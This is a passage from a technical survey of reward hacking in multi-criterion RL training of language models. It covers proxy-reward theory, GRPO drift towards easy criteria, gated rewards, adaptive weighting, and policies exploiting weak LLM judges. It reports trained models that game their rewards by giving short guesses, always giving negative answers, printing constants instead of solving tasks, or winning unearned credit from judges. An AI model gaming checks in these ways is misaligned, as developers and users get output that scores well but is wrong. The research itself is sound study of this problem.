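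Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although an incomplete proxy can do harm even when things can only get so bad. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. When this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than at the start. This seems a reasonable worry for a chatbot that usually gives honest answers and has no rubric item for honesty, but not for one whose rubric omits an item about paragraph length.

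One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the machine to keep every attribute outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. The KL penalty also discourages change, but it doesn't specifically protect those attributes.

Alternatively, a person can change the proxy regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine might destroy a large amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before the person reacts. If the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough, the person can guarantee steady improvement by always choosing the attributes with the largest benefit relative to the resources they use. Combining the remedies works better. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest and lowest ratios of benefit to resource use, and the machine holds everything else fixed, the process converges on the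 best possible state. The convergence proof assumes that the true value has no increasing returns and that the resource limit has a similarly regular shape.

Neth replies that anyone able to do all this would hardly need a proxy, because choosing the right attributes at each stage requires measuring every attribute and its effect on the true value. A more modest approach is to stop optimizing when the true value starts to fall, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Developers can approximate this by having people review sample responses during training, but the reviewers have to check qualities that the rubric doesn't cover.

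### Predicting which qualities will suffer

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model directly to AI. Their abstract presents reward hacking as a structural equilibrium instead of a correctable bug. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of a response has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
2. The evaluation reduces these to K dimensions, with K smaller than N.
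3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. With T tools that work together, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact.

Let wᵢ be the true importance of quality i and rᵢ its weight in the evaluation. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if each quality had an effective weight of

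λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, or (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to goals the agent already shares with its designers. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns. By Proposition 1, the agent then puts no more effort into the unscored qualities than the designers would want, and usually less. The proposition also implies that the total value of the agent's work is lower than it could be.

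Dividing the effective weight by the true importance gives the distortion index:

Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for scored qualities, and Dᵢ = 1 − λ for the rest.

Designers can estimate the index before deployment to see where specification gaming is likely. For instance, if a reward model gives too much weight to pleasing the user relative to accuracy, the index is higher for pleasing the user, and Wang and Huang predict that the trained model will flatter users.

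The loss arises because the effective weights are out of proportion to the true ones. Limited effort alone would not cause it, since a perfectly aligned agent with the same limit would divide its effort in the best way. Reducing many dimensions to fewer does not necessarily cause a loss either. An evaluation that is a single number equal to the true total value satisfies the second axiom, since K is 1, but maximising it causes no distortion. The formula for effective weights also assumes that some qualities have no effect on the evaluation. This assumption fits a rubric with missing items better than a judge who gives one overall grade, because that grade may reflect qualities that nobody listed.

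Effort is also less clearly defined for a language model than for a teacher. Adding the ambulance advice takes one sentence, which displaces almost nothing in a long reply but takes space from other content in a reply limited to 50 words. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion is smaller when work on one quality also improves another.

Proposition 1 proves that there is a loss but doesn't give its size. To see how much that can vary, suppose there are 100 equally important qualities, the evaluation gives the ones it covers their true weights, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The loss as a share of the best achievable value is then:

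| Qualities scored | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 50 of 100 | 5.1% | 25.8% |
| 1 of 100 | 0.5% | 46.7% |

With λ at 0.5, scoring only one of the 100 qualities does less harm than scoring half of them, because the agent spreads most of its effort evenly over the other 99. When the evaluation drives almost all of the behaviour, scoring half of the qualities loses nearly half the value. How strongly the evaluation influences behaviour therefore matters as much as how many criteria are missing.

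A scored quality with a distortion index above 1 doesn't always get too much effort, although Wang and Huang state that it does. In an example with three equally important qualities, λ at 0.5 and the same square-root returns, the evaluation weights are 1.5 and 10 times the true ones for the first two qualities, and the third isn't scored. The indices are then 1.25, 5.5 and 0.5. The first quality gets only about 5% of the effort, instead of its ideal share of a third, because the second gets nearly all of it. A higher index still means more effort here, as it will whenever the qualities are equally important and respond equally to effort.

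A designer can read a rubric's evaluation weights directly. For a learned reward model, Wang and Huang suggest estimating them from gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Nadaf built software for examining the inside of reward models, including a version of the distortion index, and tested it on two models with about 695 pairs of responses each. One analysis split the score into contributions from the model's internal parts, and another swapped those parts between responses to measure how the score changed. The two rankings of importance barely agreed, with average correlations of −0.26 and −0.03. These measurements concern parts of a network, not qualities such as honesty, but they show that a breakdown of a score can misidentify what affects it.

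### Whether evaluation must fall behind as tools multiply

Wang and Huang also argue that gaming gets worse as agents acquire more tools. With α = 1, the fifth axiom implies at least 55 qualities for 10 tools, 210 for 20 and 5,050 for 100. If designers add five checks per tool, coverage is at most 91% with 10 tools, 48% with 20 and 10% with 100. As agents gain more tools, coverage tends to zero unless evaluation effort grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

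The arithmetic is right, but the argument holds only if each quality needs its own check. Suppose an agent uses a search engine, a spreadsheet and an email program to book a meeting. Checking that the right people have the right time in their calendars tests many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reject such overall checks because a single score has only one dimension, but one number can respond to every quality, as the example of a score equal to the true value shows. However, a check on the outcome misses side effects, such as private information in the email, so designers still need to look for those.

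Proposition 1 also doesn't imply that the loss must grow as coverage shrinks. In the example above with λ at 0.5, cutting coverage from 50 qualities to 1 reduced the loss by about nine-tenths. More tools probably create more places for unscored faults, but the amount of harm depends on the tasks and on how strongly the reward shapes behaviour.

### Why proxies that nobody can game are so rare

The cleaning robot's proxy counted the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. This omission was safe as long as the robot always did the same thing, because the proxy never reversed the owner's ranking. Skalse and colleagues show why it is no longer safe once the robot can act at random.

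Each room is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans the whole house one day in six and otherwise does nothing has an average true reward of 3/6, or 0.5, and an average proxy reward of 2/6, or 0.33. The mostly idle robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though it is worth half as much to the owner.

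The general argument works the same way. If we mix the best and worst policies, both rewards rise smoothly from their minimum to their maximum as the share of the best policy increases. For any other policy, one mixture matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so someone could game the proxy. This can always happen unless both rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. In the robot's case, cleaning everything a third of the time matches the kitchen policy's true reward, and never cleaning matches its proxy reward. Cleaning everything one day in six is halfway between, and it earns a higher proxy reward than the kitchen policy but a lower true reward.

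A weighted sum can be gamed even if its weights are only slightly wrong. Suppose a minor criterion has a weight of 1 and a vital one should have a weight of 4, but the rubric gives the vital one a weight of 3. If a policy meets the vital criterion 10 percentage points less often and the minor one 35 points more often, the weighted sum rises by 0.05 with the rubric's weights, but would fall by 0.05 with the correct ones.

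Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds when bad policies are ruled out and all the remaining ones score close to the maximum on either reward. It also holds for policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic, and more generally for any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction. A limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point leaves such room too, so it can reduce the size of the loss but can't remove every reversal.

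The result is different when there are only finitely many policies, such as the eight fixed cleaning routines for three rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of the policies behave differently, there is always a proxy that nobody can game, even though it is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Their proof gradually changes the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. The reward at that point is the proxy, because it ties those two policies but ranks no pair the wrong way round. The proof shows only that such a proxy exists, so a designer's own rubric may not be one. A language model that samples its responses also isn't limited to a finite set of policies, because it can shift its probabilities by any amount.

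Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of gaming treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster and counts reversals that no training run would reach. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising flawed proxies led to gaming in five of nine settings. Which reversals do harm depends on which behaviours a policy can easily learn. Li and colleagues find that a policy can drift towards the easiest criterion even when every individual reward is sound.

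## How training drifts towards the easiest criterion

Suppose a policy solves a hard maths problem 10% of the time when it works through it, but can write a short answer whenever it tries. If the reward is one point for correctness plus one for brevity, working through the problem at length earns 0.1 on average and a short guess earns at least 1. Training therefore makes guessing more likely. Later samples contain more guesses and fewer real attempts, so training has fewer correct solutions to reinforce.

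### A model with two criteria

Li and colleagues analyse this process in a model with a single prompt and two yes-or-no criteria, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The policy chooses among three actions:

- The null action meets neither criterion.
- The auxiliary action always meets the auxiliary criterion, and also meets the primary one with probability η.
- The primary action meets both criteria with probability η. Otherwise it meets only the primary criterion with probability ρ, and neither with probability 1 − ρ.

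η measures how compatible the criteria are, and ρ measures how reliably honest work succeeds when it can't satisfy both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are as follows.

| Criteria met | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 10% |
| Primary only | 0% | 81% |
| Auxiliary only | 90% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 9% |

An aggregation rule f is symmetric if swapping the two scores leaves the reward unchanged. For any such rule, the auxiliary action's average reward exceeds the primary action's by

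(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

Under a plain sum, the last factor is 1, so the gap is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The auxiliary action earns an average reward of 1.10 and the primary action 1.01, although the primary action is correct 91% of the time and the auxiliary action only 10%. The whole gap comes from the 9% of cases in which the primary action fails and earns nothing.

Theorem 1 shows that GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the auxiliary action to 1 from any starting policy if the rule is symmetric, satisfies f(0,0) < f(0,1) ≤ f(1,1), and both η and ρ are below 1. The proof pairs up the outcomes of the two actions so that the auxiliary action's reward is always at least as high as the other's. Since a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, the auxiliary action also has the higher average advantage.

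The drift can be hard to see at first. Li and colleagues computed the average updates for groups of eight, starting with the primary action at 45%, the auxiliary action at 5% and the null action at 50%. The primary action became more common at first, because it scores higher than the null action. The auxiliary action then overtook it and reached 99% after 10,235 updates. If the true reward is 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity, the average reward rises early on but falls to 0.19 by the end, while always choosing the primary action would give 0.83.

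The theorem describes where training ends up, which may take many updates to reach. With ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, one starting policy needed a million. The result also depends on the auxiliary criterion being more reliable than correctness. If correctness were the more reliable one, the same symmetric rule would drive the policy towards it.

The drift is not always harmful. If the true reward gives the primary criterion a weight of w_P and the auxiliary one w_A, the primary action is better only when ρw_P > w_A. With true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, ρw_P is only 0.3, so the auxiliary action is better.

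### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on hard maths problems for 500 steps. The primary reward was 1 for the right final answer, and the auxiliary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens. They report pass@4, the share of test problems for which at least one of four responses is correct. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. With the gate in the last row, a response earns the auxiliary reward only when its answer is correct.

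| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With the summed reward, the policy stopped showing its working and just stated an answer. A smaller model trained the same way was asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, and it answered 1, using eight tokens. The correct answer is 4. Even these guesses beat the untrained model, probably because responses were limited to 512 tokens and many of the untrained model's solutions hit that limit.

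Another setting imitated a flawed grader by giving the auxiliary reward to any negative final answer. The correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. When the rewards were added together, the 4B model gave negative answers to almost every problem, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041.

The third task was programming, with a reward for speed. Training with a 60-millisecond limit on running time lowered pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350, while training for correctness alone raised it to 0.593. With a 3-millisecond limit, which no correct program met, pass@4 fell to 0.108 and 91% of the programs exited almost at once. In examples from the smaller model, the programs printed a constant without reading their input.

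Good performance during training did not guarantee a good final result. On the negative-answer task, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the sum kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed to 4.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for correctness-only training.

These experiments show what the mechanism can do, but not how often it occurs in practice. Li and colleagues designed all the auxiliary rewards specifically for these experiments. The 200-token limit is severe, since a model trained for correctness averages 310 tokens on the same problems, and no developer would set out to reward negative answers.

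### Why a small weight may not help

Giving the auxiliary criterion less weight does not reliably prevent collapse. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model with the negative-answer reward. Every run ended with nearly all answers negative and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% when only correctness was rewarded. Lower weights only delayed the collapse. On the 4B model, a weight of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary criterion prevented the collapse with the negative-answer reward, where pass@4 was 0.616, but not with the brevity reward, where it was 0.213.

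GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains much of this drift. On a hard prompt, all eight responses might be wrong and two of them short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short responses get a reward of 0.1 and the other six get 0. After the division, the short responses have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The advantages would be the same with a weight of 0.5 or 0.001, because the division cancels the weight.

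If one of the long responses is correct and earns 0.9, its advantage is +2.62, while the short wrong responses get −0.13 and the long wrong ones −0.47. The small weight on length keeps its effect small here, but only because the group contains a correct response, which is rare on hard prompts. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation.

Li and colleagues also calculated which weights are safe in their model when no response can meet both criteria. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the auxiliary weight has to be less than ρ times the primary weight. With the division, the largest safe ratio of auxiliary to primary weight depends on the starting policy once ρ is low. At ρ = 0.5, it was 0.52 from a start that favoured the primary action and 0.29 from one that favoured the auxiliary action. At ρ = 0.3, it was 0.21 from the first start and zero from the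 second, where even a ratio of 0.001 failed. Since training mixes easy and hard prompts, a single weight has to be safe for the hardest of them.

A KL penalty did not solve the problem either. The sum still collapsed with a multiplier of 0.01, and the policy hardly learned anything with a multiplier of 1.

### Two failures with different causes

A collapse like this can have two causes. Sometimes the merged reward is higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so maximising it leads to the bad policy. In other cases the reward is higher for the good policy, but training gets stuck at the bad one. Research on multi-reward training often treats these as one problem, though they need different fixes.

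We can tell them apart using the results from Li and colleagues. The table below combines each policy's final test scores with the weights used to train the collapsed policy.

| Auxiliary reward and model | Weights (primary, auxiliary) | Collapsed policy | Correctness-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers, 4B | 1 and 1 | 1.034 | 0.542 |
| Brevity, 4B | 1 and 1 | 1.207 | 0.702 |
| Negative answers, 1.7B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.124 | 0.283 |
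| Brevity, 4B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.473 |

With equal weights, the collapsed policies score higher, so the reward caused the collapse and a better training algorithm would not have prevented it. A policy that always answers with a negative number can earn at most about 1.05 on these problems, and training reached 1.034.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed policies earn much less reward than the same model trained on correctness alone. These weights rank the two policies in the right order, but the update rule led training to the worse one.

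The brevity run with equal weights shows both failures. The summed reward is higher for the nine-token policy, which guesses, than for the gated policy (1.207 against 1.143). Training also missed a policy that would score higher than either. The gated policy's responses are both correct and short 33.2% of the time, so a policy that wrote the same way, but broke off with a guess just before the 200-token limit, would always be short and earn at least 1.33.

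Developers can run this test by training a second policy on the primary criterion alone and scoring it with the merged reward. If the second policy scores lower than the collapsed policy, they need a different reward. If it scores higher, they should check the update rule, or whether the policy ever produces a correct response to hard prompts.

### A gate on the auxiliary reward

The gate that Li and colleagues propose works on the reward itself. With one primary and one auxiliary criterion, it is

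R = R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. For several auxiliary criteria, the formula replaces λR_A with the sum of such terms and λ with the sum of their multipliers.

Theorem 2 gives the opposite result when the gate uses the right primary criterion, η is below 1, and both ρ and λ are above 0. The average updates then drive the probability of the primary action to 1 from any starting policy. In the example with η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the auxiliary action now earns 0.10 and the primary action earns 0.505. From the same starting policy as before, the probability of the primary action reached 99% after 395 updates.

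The gate nearly eliminated the damage from incompatible rewards. With the negative-answer reward, the 4B model's pass@4 was 0.632, compared with 0.634 for correctness alone. The programming scores were 0.595 with the 60-millisecond reward and 0.585 with the 3-millisecond reward, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone. The gate can also lead to useful speedups. In one example, a model replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data.

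The size of the bonus, λ, mattered little. For the 1.7B model trained on correctness and brevity, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone and 11.9% for the sum. When the 4B model trained on correctness, brevity and negative answers together, accuracy was 45.2% with the gate and 1.8% with the sum.

Training for brevity still lowered performance, because among correct answers the gate favours the shorter ones. The 4B model lost 5.3 points of pass@4. Two Llama models with a 128-token target lost more, with accuracy falling from 76.6% to 65.7% and 62.7%.

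Some designs open the gate gradually. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose plain sum gave credit for good habits even when the answer was wrong. The replacement was

R = F₁ + F₁ × sigmoid(F₁) × (grounding + cost + redundancy + action penalty)

where F₁ grades the answer from 0 to 1, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The terms in brackets count for nothing at F₁ = 0, for 31% of their value at 0.5 and for 73% at 1. A gate like this needs limits on any penalties inside it. If they add up to less than about −1.37, a perfect answer earns a negative reward and a completely wrong one earns zero.

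### Choosing the primary criterion by experiment

To use a gate, somebody has to decide which criterion comes first. That is easy for maths, but Li and colleagues also offer an automatic method called anchor election. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each criterion alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved, and make the criterion with the smallest movement the primary one. The copies are used only for this test.

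The researchers measure how far each copy moves from the original model as a KL divergence per token. Each copy writes responses to 256 prompts, and the researchers average the log of the ratio between each token's probability under the copy and its probability under the original. They reason that shortcuts usually look unlike anything the original model would write. For the 4B model, the copy trained on brevity moved 4.18 and the copy trained on correctness moved 1.01. The copy trained on correctness moved the least in all eight combinations of model and task.

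The direction of the divergence matters. If 5% of a copy's responses are a new kind of text and the rest are unchanged, a divergence measured on the original model's responses can't exceed 0.051, however bizarre the new text is, because the original model never writes it. On the 4B brevity task, this reversed measure gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so it would have selected brevity.

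However, small movement doesn't make a criterion important, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If the starting model is already polite in almost every response, a politeness criterion gives nearly every group equal rewards and barely changes the policy. The method could then give politeness priority over correctness. It also assumes that exactly one criterion deserves priority, which doesn't suit a medical reply that must be both accurate and safe. Developers who already know which criterion matters most have little reason to let the method choose.

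### Weights that change during training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar drift with more ordinary rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. The length score was 1 for any response up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, so shortening a response that was already under 2,800 tokens didn't raise its length score. But a short response is the surest way to close the required tags before reaching the limit.

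Between training steps 35 and 40, the average merged reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined score for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2, which more than made up for the lost accuracy. Responses became much shorter, and soon most were wrong answers with perfect format and length.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For K criteria, the weight of criterion i is

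wᵢ = K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ / (the sum of the same product over all criteria)

with

Sᵢ = ln(1 + e^(k_s(m̄ − mᵢ))), Vᵢ = 1 + λsᵢ/(mᵢ + ε), Pᵢ = ln(1 + e^(−k_pΔᵢ))

mᵢ is the running average score of criterion i, m̄ is the mean of these averages across criteria, sᵢ is the spread of the criterion's scores, Δᵢ is the latest change in mᵢ, and ε is a small constant. A criterion gains weight if it lags behind the others (S), if its scores vary a lot relative to their average (V), or if it has stopped improving (P). The constants k_s, k_p and λ control how strong these effects are.

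Suppose accuracy, format and length are all yes-or-no scores. Accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, and none of these averages is changing. With the maths settings of k_s = 5 and λ = 1, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.60 and the other two get about 0.20 each.

The table gives average scores on three maths benchmarks, as percentages. DRBO-delta is an earlier method that gives more weight to the criteria improving fastest.

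| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Adaptive weights gave the best accuracy, but most of their lead over fixed weights comes from avoiding a loss of accuracy during training, since the untrained model already scored 55.92%. The adaptive policy has a lower plain mean across the three scores than both of the other trained policies. It beats DRBO-delta on a weighted average only if accuracy gets more than about 73% of the weight. That priority is sensible in maths, but Yuan and colleagues' claim that this is the best trade-off depends on a judgment about how much accuracy matters relative to the other criteria.

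The table shows both causes of failure. DRBO-delta beats fixed equal weights on all three scores, so training with fixed weights failed to find a policy with a higher equal-weight sum. The adaptive policy is more accurate than DRBO-delta but has a lower mean score, so the equal-weight sum ranks these two policies in the wrong order if accuracy matters most.

The formula raises the weight of whichever criterion is lagging, regardless of its importance, so a difficult but trivial formatting rule would get the same help as accuracy. Designers can multiply these weights by fixed ones of their own, but this didn't clearly help. With fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other criteria, the adaptive method reached 60.19% accuracy, about the same as without them. The fixed weights alone gave 45.92%.

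The gains were larger on a task where models answered questions from retrieved passages and cited them. With Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive weights raised correctness from 37.42% to 65.72% and citation quality from 81.00% to 85.39%, so training with fixed weights had again stalled. One flawed response cited the right document and described a government department at length, but never gave the name the question asked for. For open-ended chat, where the three scores came from one reward model and mostly rose together, the overall score improved only from 78.92 to 79.50.

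Most of these figures come from single runs. One of the maths benchmarks, AIME, has only 30 different problems, so a ten-point difference there is about three problems. The default settings also gave the highest average accuracy of those tested. The others ranged from 54.45% to 59.09%, and two fell below the untrained model, though all comfortably beat fixed equal weights.

### Normalising each criterion separately

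The methods so far change the reward. It is also possible to change how GRPO uses it, by normalising each criterion within the group before adding them up:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ × (rᵢₖ − mean of criterion k) / (standard deviation of criterion k)

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposes normalising each criterion separately and weighting them equally, because ordinary GRPO favours whichever score varies most. The paper proves that, for uncorrelated criteria and large groups, the correlation between a criterion and ordinary GRPO's advantage equals the criterion's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two criteria have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both are 0.71.

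Consider four translations scored for accuracy and readability. The accuracy scores are close together and the readability scores are spread out.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.3 | −1.32 | −0.13 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.5 | −0.37 | +0.28 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.9 | +1.43 | +0.61 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.7 | +0.26 | −0.77 |

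Ordinary GRPO reinforces D, the least accurate translation, and suppresses B. Separate normalisation does the opposite, although C still comes first.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the effects of this imbalance when they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into readable Japanese. With ordinary GRPO, the policy avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote in English. The readability formula gave one of these English outputs a score of 0.99. On translation into Chinese, 68.7% of outputs after ordinary GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after training with separate normalisation.

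Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text to ordinary GRPO was simpler than separate normalisation and worked almost as well. The share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and a language model preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for separate normalisation with the same penalty.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each criterion separately for another reason. Suppose a group has two responses and two yes-or-no criteria, and the first response meets neither. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using n − 1 in the standard deviation) whether the second response meets one criterion or both. With separate normalisation, they are −1.41 and +1.41 if it meets both, so meeting both produces a larger update than meeting one. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together.

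GDPO also applies the weights after the division, so a small weight no longer cancels within a group. In the group of eight wrong answers, a brevity weight of 0.1 gives the two short responses a tenth of the advantage that a weight of 1 would, before the batch-wide rescaling. But the update still favours the short wrong answers, because correctness is the same for all eight and contributes nothing.

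Training therefore still tends to improve the easy criterion first. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Correctness recovered better under GDPO, ending at 29.4% on AIME, compared with 23.1% under GRPO and 29.8% before training.

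In a larger model, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share. Giving the length reward only to correct answers, an earlier form of the gate, worked better than changing the weights. With GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

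Separate normalisation alone was not enough to prevent the drift in tests by Li and colleagues. On the 4B brevity task, MO-GRPO also ended with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.217. Theorem 1 doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because the method's advantages depend on more than the merged reward. But in their numerical model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO still drifted to the auxiliary action whenever η was below 0.18. Above that, the outcome depended on the starting policy. In the maths experiment by Yuan and colleagues, GDPO with fixed equal weights had an accuracy of 52.54%, well above GRPO's 37.53% but below that of the untrained model. Adding adaptive weights raised GDPO's accuracy to 57.24%.

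Equal influence is also the wrong aim when some criteria matter more than others. Ichihara and colleagues give safety and style as an example, and suggest adding weights, as GDPO does.

### When every answer is correct

Even with a gate and separate normalisation, training can penalise a slightly long response to an easy prompt more than a wrong response to a harder one. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of eight correct responses, one of which has a length score 0.01 lower than the rest. Correctness contributes nothing because all eight are correct, and normalisation magnifies the tiny difference in length score, so that response gets a combined score of −2.47. In another group, four responses are correct with full length scores and four are wrong, and each wrong response gets −1.87.

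Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GDPO on a mixture of maths, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task had a gated length reward, and writing also had a gated score from a reward model. Removing all the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3.

The CONCUR method adjusts the normalised auxiliary scores within each group as little as possible to meet two conditions. A response with a higher primary score than another can't have a lower auxiliary score, and all responses with the maximum primary score must have the same auxiliary score. The length reward then has no effect in the group of eight correct answers.

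With this adjustment, the maths score rose from 41.33 to 48.76 and the writing score from 62.31 to 68.59. On all three models tested, the average over 15 benchmarks was more than four points above GDPO's. The writing gains were smaller when a judge not used in training did the scoring. On one model, dropping the gated rewards still gave better maths and programming scores.

CONCUR achieves this in maths by giving up the original purpose of the length reward, which was to favour short correct answers over long ones. Correct maths answers earned lower length scores by the end of training than before it. The ordering condition can also be too strict. If a judge grades one essay 0.81 and another 0.80, CONCUR never lets an auxiliary score favour the second, even if the difference is only noise in the judge's grading.

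## Rubrics scored by a language model

When a language model judges responses against a rubric, the policy can score well with a bad response in two ways. The judge may credit something the response doesn't contain, or the rubric may omit something that matters. Suppose a rubric for the chest pain question requires advice about calling an ambulance. The judge might wrongly pass a reply that only says "seek help if you feel worse". Even if it applies this criterion correctly, it could give full marks to a reply that includes the ambulance advice but also recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, because no criterion covers doses.

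### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same.

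A panel of three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Because the responses and rubrics were the same, any gap between the training score and the panel's score came from the judges.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated how much of that credit the panel rejected:

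exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three reference judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the policy gains credit for criteria with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, and all three reference judges reject the last two, the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. This is a cautious estimate because it counts only unanimous rejections.

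| Field and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

The weak judge's agreement with the panel before training poorly predicted how well it would work as a reward. In medicine, it disagreed with the panel's majority on only 17% of criteria, yet by the end of training the panel rejected 65% of the new credit. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, did no better, as their rejection rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

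The rate can rise even if the policy gets no better at fooling the judge, because the judge's random errors make up a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows. However, performance also fell late in training on a separate benchmark, HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak medical judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

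### How judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. They had language models describe and sort the errors, which fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the response supplies only some. For example, a judge might pass a reply that recommends a scan when the criterion also requires the reason for it.
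- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers something the response never says. A reply that tells a patient to "follow the usual precautions" might get credit for naming a particular drug interaction.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The response covers the right topic but not the required point. One real criterion requires the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A loose judge might accept a general remark that the blood changes.

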